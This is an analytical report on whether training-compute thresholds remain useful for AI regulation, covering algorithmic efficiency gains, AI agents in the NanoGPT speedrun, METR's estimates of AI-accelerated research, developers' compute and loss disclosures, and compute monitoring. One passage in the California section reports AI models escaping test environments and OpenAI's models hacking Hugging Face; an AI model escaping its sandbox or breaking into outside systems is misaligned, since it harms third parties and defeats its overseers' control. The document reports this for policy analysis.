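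A 35-fold gain in 25 months is a factor of 5.5 a year, but this rate depends on the starting point. The first recipe left out many improvements that other developers already used, so contestants could make several years of progress in months. Measured from the original GPT-2 of 2019, the compute needed fell by a factor of only about 1.6 or 1.7 a year. This is close to the rate Patel and Han found in their experiments on models and data.

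Muon is the clearest case of a speedrun discovery that worked in much larger models. It could be tested in minutes on eight chips, and two Chinese developers later used it to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, both large open models. Most other speedrun methods have no such record. A trick that suits a run of just over a minute may do nothing for one that takes months, and the published history leaves out failed attempts, just as Barnett's catalogue does. The speedrun therefore shows that an important method can be found with very little compute, but it doesn't show that most methods found this way are important.

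### AI agents join the search

The speedrun can also be used to test whether AI systems can do this work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the speedrun's history into 19 tasks. In each, an AI agent receives the training script of one record, sometimes with hints, and has to reproduce the next improvement. This measures whether an agent can implement an existing idea, which is useful in research, but not whether it can discover a new one.

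Agents then began to set records too. Between late 2025 and early 2026, the official history credited four records to AI systems from specialist companies, each jointly with a person. The systems improved memory use, merged some calculations and adjusted training schedules. One of them, Station, found that the compiled code was not applying a setting, a mistake that people had missed for months. All four records involved known ideas or modest adaptations, as did many human records from the same period. Nobody has published how many attempts the agents needed or how much guidance they had.

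Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) is much more detailed. For two weeks in spring 2026, the company let two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, work on a version of the competition that fixes the model and the data. Contestants try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible, and may change only the optimiser, the schedules, the starting values and a few related settings. Every step processes the same amount of data, so training compute falls roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

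The agents made about 10,000 runs, which took about 14,000 chip-hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950. The best human result was 2,990 steps, so the agents saved at most 2%. At 40% of peak speed, the search used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or twenty months of the 10^21 FLOP monthly budget in the earlier example. Researchers under a tight cap could not search this way, though they could still try a few well-chosen ideas.

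The agents were good at testing settings and combining methods but much worse at having new ideas. Claude Code's record used Contra-Muon, a variant that a human contestant had published during the competition, and Claude Code found it only after the researchers had restarted the agent. The record's exact combination of methods was new, but the main ones came from people. In a separate trial, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the starting recipe.

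Poor testing may explain part of the failure. Prime Intellect found that the agents sometimes tried a new optimiser without first adjusting the learning rate, which can make a good method look bad. The agents also kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When the researchers had Claude Code remove the unnecessary parts, its result improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record. The company intervened around 100 times and describes the experiment as a lower bound on what agents could do.

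Newer models did better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on the same task. After 24 hours, GPT-5.5 had reached 3,234 steps and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 had reached 3,010. Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record. These figures imply a human record of about 2,600 steps, so people (perhaps with AI help) had made more progress since May than the agents made in their two weeks. The difference between the two models supports the premise that stronger models search better, but the step counts do not show whether Fable 5 invented anything.

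In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. It randomly assigned them help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result shows that people completed an engineering task faster with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6. No group worked without AI, so the study does not measure the benefit of AI help over no help. A script can also run faster without using fewer operations.

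In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on a wider range of tasks relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

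In the search for training methods that use less compute, a small run gives a clear score, so AI agents can try thousands of settings and keep the best. Deciding which new ideas to test, or whether a small gain will hold in a large model, takes more judgement.

### How much faster research becomes

Even large savings of time on particular tasks may speed up AI progress only a little. Ryan Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written in early April, estimated that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only one part of research labour, and better algorithms require compute for experiments as well as labour. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and larger training runs and more spending on data account for the rest.

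Greenblatt presents these as best guesses without a formula, but simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If all research labour is engineering and labour matters as much as experiment compute, a 1.6-fold speed-up in labour makes algorithmic progress √1.6 = 1.26 times as fast. If algorithms account for 70% of progress, the overall pace rises by 0.7 × 0.26, or about 18%.

Greenblatt also explains why researchers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If they estimate how much longer their present work would take without AI, they may answer anywhere from 3 to 20 times. But they now do more of the tasks AI is useful for, including some of low value. A better measure is how much faster they would have to work without AI to be just as happy as they are with it, which is what the figure of 1.6 estimates.

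By November, METR had evidence of a much larger effect. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

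The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. A benchmark index also can't show whether AI systems are inventing new recipes or helping people test their own ideas sooner.

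The result surprised several specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt's April figures describe earlier models, so they could have been right at the time. They are now out of date, at least for Anthropic, but the reasoning behind them still holds, and it implies that AI is speeding up research labour by much more than two times.

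Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If better recipes account for a share s of progress and compute growth stays the same, doubling the overall pace requires recipes to improve

1 + 1/s

times as fast as before. At s = 60%, this is 2.7 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up must keep growing to hold the new pace, and Cotra's rough estimate for the present is 10 times.

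Anthropic's staff have informally reported a labour speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure. The agreement is weak support, because those reports could easily be biased in the way Greenblatt described. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on how important experiments are. If labour counted for two thirds of the research input instead of half, a threefold improvement would need a labour speed-up of only 5.2 times instead of 9.

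The METR result bears on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold AI researchers back. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling driven by extra labour rules out the strongest bottleneck views, in which progress can't outpace the growth of compute. Such a doubling would be hard to reconcile with the version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate in which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. But Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and that progress might slow if many of the best methods only appear at larger scales. The argument also depends on METR being right that AI caused the acceleration. If some of it came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, the result is weaker evidence about the effect of labour and stronger evidence about how quickly good ideas run out.

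A speed-up of this size would also make a compute threshold outdated sooner. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability had been falling threefold a year and recipes now improve 2.5 times as fast. The compute needed would then fall by a factor of 3^2.5, or about 16, each year, and a capability that first took ten times the threshold's compute could be reproduced at the threshold after 10 months instead of 25. This assumes that gains at the frontier also reduce the compute needed to reproduce older capabilities, which METR did not measure. Other developers would benefit only once they had the methods, and Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

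## Developers' disclosures about their own training runs

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models take to train. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. He also credited better algorithms with a large share of recent gains in capability, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

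### Frontier models below the American threshold

By McCandlish's account, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under California's law, and they would not be under New York's or Illinois's. Anthropic is still a frontier developer in California if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but some of the law's duties, such as publishing a transparency report with each new frontier model, do not apply to models below the threshold.

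The statement also weakens the assumption that leading developers will put all their savings into larger training runs, keeping their best models well above a fixed threshold. In 2026 Anthropic advanced the frontier with at least some models that stayed under the 10^26 FLOP threshold the US government chose in 2023. The European threshold may have remained more reliable, since a model can use considerably less than 10^26 FLOP and still exceed 10^25.

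According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified in a follow-up that the compute figure includes post-training. This means that the compute used for reinforcement learning, which has contributed a lot to recent models, also fitted under the threshold. A figure for pretraining alone would be much less informative, because a developer that used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining would have used twice the stated amount.

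McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, did not explain how Anthropic counts, and did not name the models above the threshold. The counting method could change the result because a developer can keep training an existing base model instead of starting a new one, and release a product at each stage. If it runs three stages of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each, every stage is below 10^26, but the last model has taken 1.8 × 10^26 in total. The state laws count the original run together with later modifications. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes McCandlish's figure as the compute for a single training run, which leaves open whether Anthropic adds the stages together. Distillation raises a similar question because the parent model's training is counted in another total.

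Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who estimates the size of AI training runs, guessed at the missing names in a reply to backslashN. Nesov reads the statement as compatible with the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. The models below that threshold would then include some of the Opus series, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

Nesov also had to revise an earlier estimate, which shows how far off an informed outsider can be. The earlier guess for the Opus 4 models was 3 × 10^26 FLOP, based on about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. Nesov now suggests about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. Putting both guesses into the short formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives

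- earlier: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP;
- revised: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The revised total is about a quarter of the earlier one and lies below the American threshold. Nesov had assumed 8-bit training and now thinks 16-bit more likely, which may explain part of the original error. A chip performs at least twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so an estimate based on the number of chips depends on which format the developer used.

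Mistakes of this size also affect statistical estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls, because several of these estimates rely on outsiders' guesses about the training compute of Claude and other closed models. If those guesses are too high mainly for recent models, the requirement has fallen faster than estimated, but the rate hardly changes if they are equally too high for old and new models.

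McCandlish's claim about algorithms is harder to assess, since Anthropic has not published which methods it used or how much each one saved. It has some support from METR's October finding that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) points out that this finding could still allow for a one-time jump in compute when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. dprkay reasons that if better algorithms explain why Mythos Preview was so much stronger than Opus 4.7, Anthropic must have given Opus 4.7 unusually little compute. McCandlish's statement a month later made that more plausible, but without a compute total for either model, nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it.

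DeepSeek disclosed far more about DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Its technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so pretraining took

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. The 2.664 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for pretraining provide a check on the total. At a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, those hours allow at most 9.6 × 10^24 operations, and the calculated total is a plausible 34% of that. Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, had used more than eleven times as much compute, yet DeepSeek reported better results than Llama's on most of its tests. DeepSeek's figures leave out earlier research and small-scale experiments, as the legal counts mostly do. A strong model had therefore come in under both thresholds two years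 before McCandlish's statement, but DeepSeek was a follower with restricted access to chips, while Anthropic is one of the leaders.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss records

On 22 November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that competitors could see from the figures where OpenAI stands, but considered a shared measure for safety standards more urgent.

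Pachocki reports loss as log-perplexity. If p is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over n tokens is

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

Raising e to the power of the log-perplexity gives the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (2.5), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 (2.1) began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70. The differences look small because even GPT-3.5 predicted most tokens of the test text easily, and later models improved only on the harder ones.

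Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the trend for METR two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, using figures for 13 OpenAI models. All the models were tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The researchers fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of about 4 to 10 times.

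Loss did fall in 2026 on OpenAI's test, but the fall was "seven times faster" than the earlier trend partly because that trend was almost flat. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by 0.07 to 0.09 from 2022 to early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounts for about 0.08. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved for almost three years after GPT-4, until GPT-5.2.

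Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded the same day as McCandlish's statement with Anthropic's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The record runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model shows a large drop in loss and scores well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR found the change less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat.

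The two charts don't show which company has the better model. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). For example, developers split text into tokens differently, so two models that predict a passage equally well can have different losses per token. If each model's total loss on the passage is 1,000, the loss per token is 1.00 for a model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and 1.11 for one that splits it into 900 longer tokens.

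The same difficulty may affect comparisons within OpenAI's chart, because GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this. If the newer method makes longer tokens, the chart understates progress at that point and makes the following years look flatter than they were. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised another possible distortion. OpenAI tests its models on code, and developers now train models more heavily on code, so a falling loss could partly reflect the choice of training data rather than better prediction in general.

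### Larger runs or better recipes

Loss by itself cannot show whether a developer has found a cheaper recipe. In a simplified scaling law,

L = E + K × (G × C)^(−b),

C is training compute, G is the efficiency of the recipe, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and K and b are constants. Because G and C appear only as a product, a developer that reaches a loss that would once have taken nine times the compute may have run the old recipe nine times as long, made the recipe nine times as efficient, or tripled both compute and efficiency. A compute threshold would count only the increase in compute.

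Even the product is uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows E and b for its test text. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.1. The growth in G × C needed to go from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 then depends heavily on E:

| Assumed E | Growth in G × C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 times |
| 0.3 | 17 times |
| 0.5 | 95 times |

As the loss gets closer to its floor, each further reduction takes more effective compute. If the loss starts falling faster, the growth of effective compute could therefore have sped up by much more, but readers cannot tell from OpenAI's chart how much of that speedup came from the training recipe.

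OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 more than a year apart, but the two models have similar losses. GPT-4.5 reached its low loss because it was larger than its predecessors. GPT-5.5 could have matched it with a smaller training run and better training methods, or with a run of similar size, and the loss chart would look the same in either case.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that METR should have compared its findings with an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In spring 2026 it completed a model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the company, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply its saved-up improvements and make use of all the chips it had bought in the meantime. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2, enough time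 for another large run, since outsiders usually estimate that these take three to four months.

gw does not regard this as proven, only as the explanation to beat. It fits the long flat stretch well, and it would make the recent slope a poor guide to 2027, because a company can catch up on two lost years only once. The steady fall at Anthropic, which had no such stall, also points that way. But the explanation needs both larger runs and better recipes, so it does not reduce the acceleration to extra compute. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing the training compute of the 13 models next to their losses.

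Pachocki's post is also relevant to whether AI systems speed up the search for better recipes. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Pachocki has unusually good information, but this is a forecast, and the loss record contains no evidence about who or what found OpenAI's recent improvements.

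### What loss leaves out

A model's abilities can also improve a great deal without any change in pretraining loss. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't affect that loss. The best models have gained about 16.6 points a year on the index, so a 22-point difference is more than a year of progress at the frontier.

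Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the same effect in 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov calculated each base model's loss in a way that does not depend on how the model splits text, then predicted the finished model's capability from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress did not show up in loss.

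Ivanov's study also answers part of Ord's objection. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text or a mixture of other material instead of code. However, 19 open models are weak evidence about closed ones, and Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies.

OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a change in trend then. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they produce while working on an answer. Improvement in this skill could have raised test scores in the years when loss was flat and contributed less once loss began to fall again. Techkoll reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis and that the note has had less review than METR's usual reports.

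For a compute threshold, these results mean that a capable model can come from pretraining that uses less compute, better use of post-training, or both. Pretraining loss would not show how much compute went into reinforcement learning or what abilities it added. McCandlish's statement is less precise than a loss curve, since it gives only an upper limit for an unspecified majority of models, but it concerns the quantity that the laws count.

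### California's review of its law

On 18 November, shortly before these disclosures, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a review of the state's AI safety rules by its Government Operations Agency. The agency consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. Its recommendations, set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are considerably stricter than SB 53. Under them, the state would write baseline safety standards, and developers would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order a developer to shut a model down in an emergency.

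California's threshold remains 10^26 FLOP, and the governor's recommendations do not include a new compute figure to replace it. Two of the recommendations could still reduce the law's dependence on that figure. The baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, so a developer could not avoid them by training with less compute. The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. A cap would apply to the search for better models, which a threshold for finished models does not cover.

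The review followed a series of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments. In one, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the hack. The compute threshold may not be the reason, because SB 53 also defines narrowly which incidents a developer must report. For example, loss of control over a frontier model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that injures nobody could fall outside that part of the definition even if the model was trained with ten times the threshold's compute. Lowering the threshold would bring more models under the law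 without changing which incidents their developers must report.

自由時報 reports that Anthropic had already proposed in June to lower the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its present level. McCandlish still considers compute important for AI research, but wants governments to pay more attention to what models can do and how much AI is involved in developing its successors.

### Two readings of the disclosure

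backslashN sees McCandlish's statement as very bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. The example is Plan A, a proposal under which developers would share their algorithmic advances publicly. Its authors considered this safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to turn those advances into a dangerous model. Better algorithms shrink the cluster that someone would need, so at some point the unmonitored chips are enough. backslashN suspects that this point is close and may already have arrived, but hopes to have misunderstood the implications. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, draws the narrower conclusion that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed, and that a pause under the plan could therefore not last as long.

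Nesov replied that the consequences depend on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Most Claude models may be below 10^26 FLOP, but the strongest need not be. Nesov's figures, all of them estimates, are as follows. Fable 5.0 may have needed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Improvements that became available in 2026, after its pretraining, may make training about three times as efficient. Reproducing Fable 5.0 with those improvements would then take

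(3 × 10^26) / 3 = 10^26 FLOP,

and a model at the level of Fable 5.2 would take more. Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next larger base model, whose pretraining the company has delayed until January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

For now, the size of the clusters required supports Nesov's view. A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. The 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B would take about six months, but a cluster of that size is hard to hide. If McCandlish's statement is accurate, leading developers need less compute than outsiders believed, but a model just under 10^26 FLOP is still far beyond the reach of a small secret project.

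Nesov's reply gives little lasting reassurance, though. On the same estimates, a developer could already reproduce Fable 5.0 with compute right at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so any further efficiency gain would put the requirement below it. If the requirement fell by a factor of three to ten each year, it would reach 10^25 FLOP within one to about two years. The thousand chips that need almost eight years today could then finish the run in less than ten months. Nesov also assumes that the dangerous abilities first appear in models as strong as Fable. If an Opus model below the threshold already has one of them, laws that rely on that threshold have never covered that ability.

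## Policy analyses of what compute monitoring can still detect

When a dangerous model falls below a compute threshold, how much that matters depends on what the threshold is for. A regulator can use compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely. A legislature can use it to trigger legal duties such as audits and incident reports. States that agree to ban or pause the training of very capable models can use it to check compliance.

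Errors matter much more in some of these uses than in others. A filter that flags a harmless model leads to an unnecessary test, and if it misses a dangerous one, the regulator may still learn of the danger by testing a similar model. Mistakes in a legal trigger are more serious, because a developer wrongly included keeps paying for compliance and one wrongly left out has no obligations. Errors matter most for a ban, since one missed training run can produce the model it was meant to prevent.

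Suppose inspectors have a 99% chance of detecting any secret training run, independently of the others. The chance of detecting every run is 95% if five groups try, but below 1% if 500 do. A filter with the same error rate would miss about five of 500 dangerous models and leave the regulator the other 495 to study.

Existing and proposed rules use compute thresholds as filters, triggers and bans, sometimes in combination. The European threshold is partly a filter, because a provider can rebut the presumption of systemic risk, while the American state thresholds are triggers. The clearest example of a ban is an agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Ruiloba Portilla (2026) in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, countries would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. *The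 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to prepare, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to design them around the outcome they want.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the essay's central claim, that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker concluded that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

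Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers that draws on the essay, disputes both assumptions behind the thresholds: that more training compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous. It challenges the first assumption with results from a public leaderboard of open models, where models with fewer than 13 billion parameters often matched or beat larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B.

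That example overstates the saving because it compares parameter counts rather than compute. Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, training took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters as Llama but used only about five times as much compute.

The link between capability and risk is even weaker. Cohere pointed out that risk also depends on what the training data contains, how people deploy the model and how much safety work the developer has done. In medicine and aviation, by contrast, regulators have good evidence connecting threshold measures, such as a baby's birth weight, to the harms they want to prevent. Cohere also worried that developers would game the thresholds and that large models would draw attention away from harms that smaller ones already cause.

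Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but misjudged what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a very crude proxy. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to raise its capabilities, and higher capabilities tend to raise the risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected the steps, the correlation between compute and risk would be

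0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51,

and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds are good enough for a low-burden decision that a regulator can reverse. In their scheme, crossing the threshold leads to notification, capability tests and a few precautions. The test results determine which safeguards the developer needs, and the developer can drop any precaution that proves unnecessary. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carries out a full ecological risk assessment.

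Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is harder to game than benchmark scores. A developer that cuts compute while keeping the same training recipe gets a weaker model, whereas it could lower its score on a particular benchmark without giving up much real ability. More efficient recipes do weaken the threshold, but they regard these as natural progress rather than circumvention.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in autumn 2024, argues that compute thresholds save money by limiting how many models need testing. If regulators dropped the thresholds and measured danger directly, every new model would need expensive tests, including thousands that pose no foreseeable risk. Large companies could afford this, but many start-ups could not. Regulating by capability therefore still requires some way to decide which models to test.

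This is a strong argument for having a filter, but capability tests correct only the filter's false positives. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous and a threshold flags 50 models, 16 of them dangerous. The tests can clear the 34 harmless models that were flagged, but the four dangerous models below the threshold are never tested. Only the European Commission can still designate such a model, so Heim and Koessler's reply to Hooker is a much better defense of the European threshold than of the American ones.

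The reply also depends on the link between compute and risk weakening slowly. Heim and Koessler expected a shift gradual enough that regulators could respond by updating thresholds. A tenfold yearly fall may be smooth, but it would still be too fast for most legislatures to keep up with.

A fixed compute threshold also flags more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A regulator could then have too many models to examine and still miss some of the dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler therefore do not think it is obvious whether regulators should raise or lower a threshold.

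### Who reaches a new capability first

The case for a filter is strongest if dangerous abilities appear first in models from a few large developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this could remain true even as training gets cheaper. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money invested in compute, f_h turns money into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better recipes improve f_a. Either improvement has two effects. Under the access effect, a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model, and this helps the largest developers too.

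Suppose a capability needs 10^27 FLOP at first and the requirement falls tenfold each year. Three developers that can afford runs of 10^26, 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP would reach the capability after one, two and four years. By the time the smallest developer reaches it, the largest can train a model that would have taken 10^30 FLOP at the start. If the largest also increases its spending, as the leading companies have done, its lead grows further.

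Pilz and colleagues name several conditions under which this pattern does not hold. If performance reaches a level where further improvement is no longer useful, the others catch up with the leaders. Specialised models may also become dangerous without a large training run. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, at most a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed.

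Another complication is that Pilz and colleagues rank developers by their spending on compute, while a threshold applies to each model. The developers the theory predicts may therefore reach a capability first without their models crossing the threshold, as with Anthropic's frontier models below 10^26 FLOP.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can be used to test the performance effect. If it holds, they should trail the best closed models, most of which come from the companies with the largest budgets. Several groups have measured the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its estimates since 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks offensive cyber ability and cites its July estimate of the gap in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open models took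 to reach earlier frontier scores. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on eight private and nine public benchmarks.

| Source | Time of estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
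| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Benchmark scores | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Every estimate puts the closed models ahead, as the performance effect predicts, but the lead is short. The figures from private benchmarks are probably more reliable, because developers can't train for questions they haven't seen. All the estimates may also understate the leaders' real advantage, since companies such as Anthropic have stronger models they haven't released.

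The lag is weak evidence about small developers. The leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). As a rough calculation, if the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, it falls by a factor of only about 2.2 in four months. A developer would need nearly half the leader's compute to catch up in that time through general progress alone, though distillation could reduce this. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would have to wait two years.

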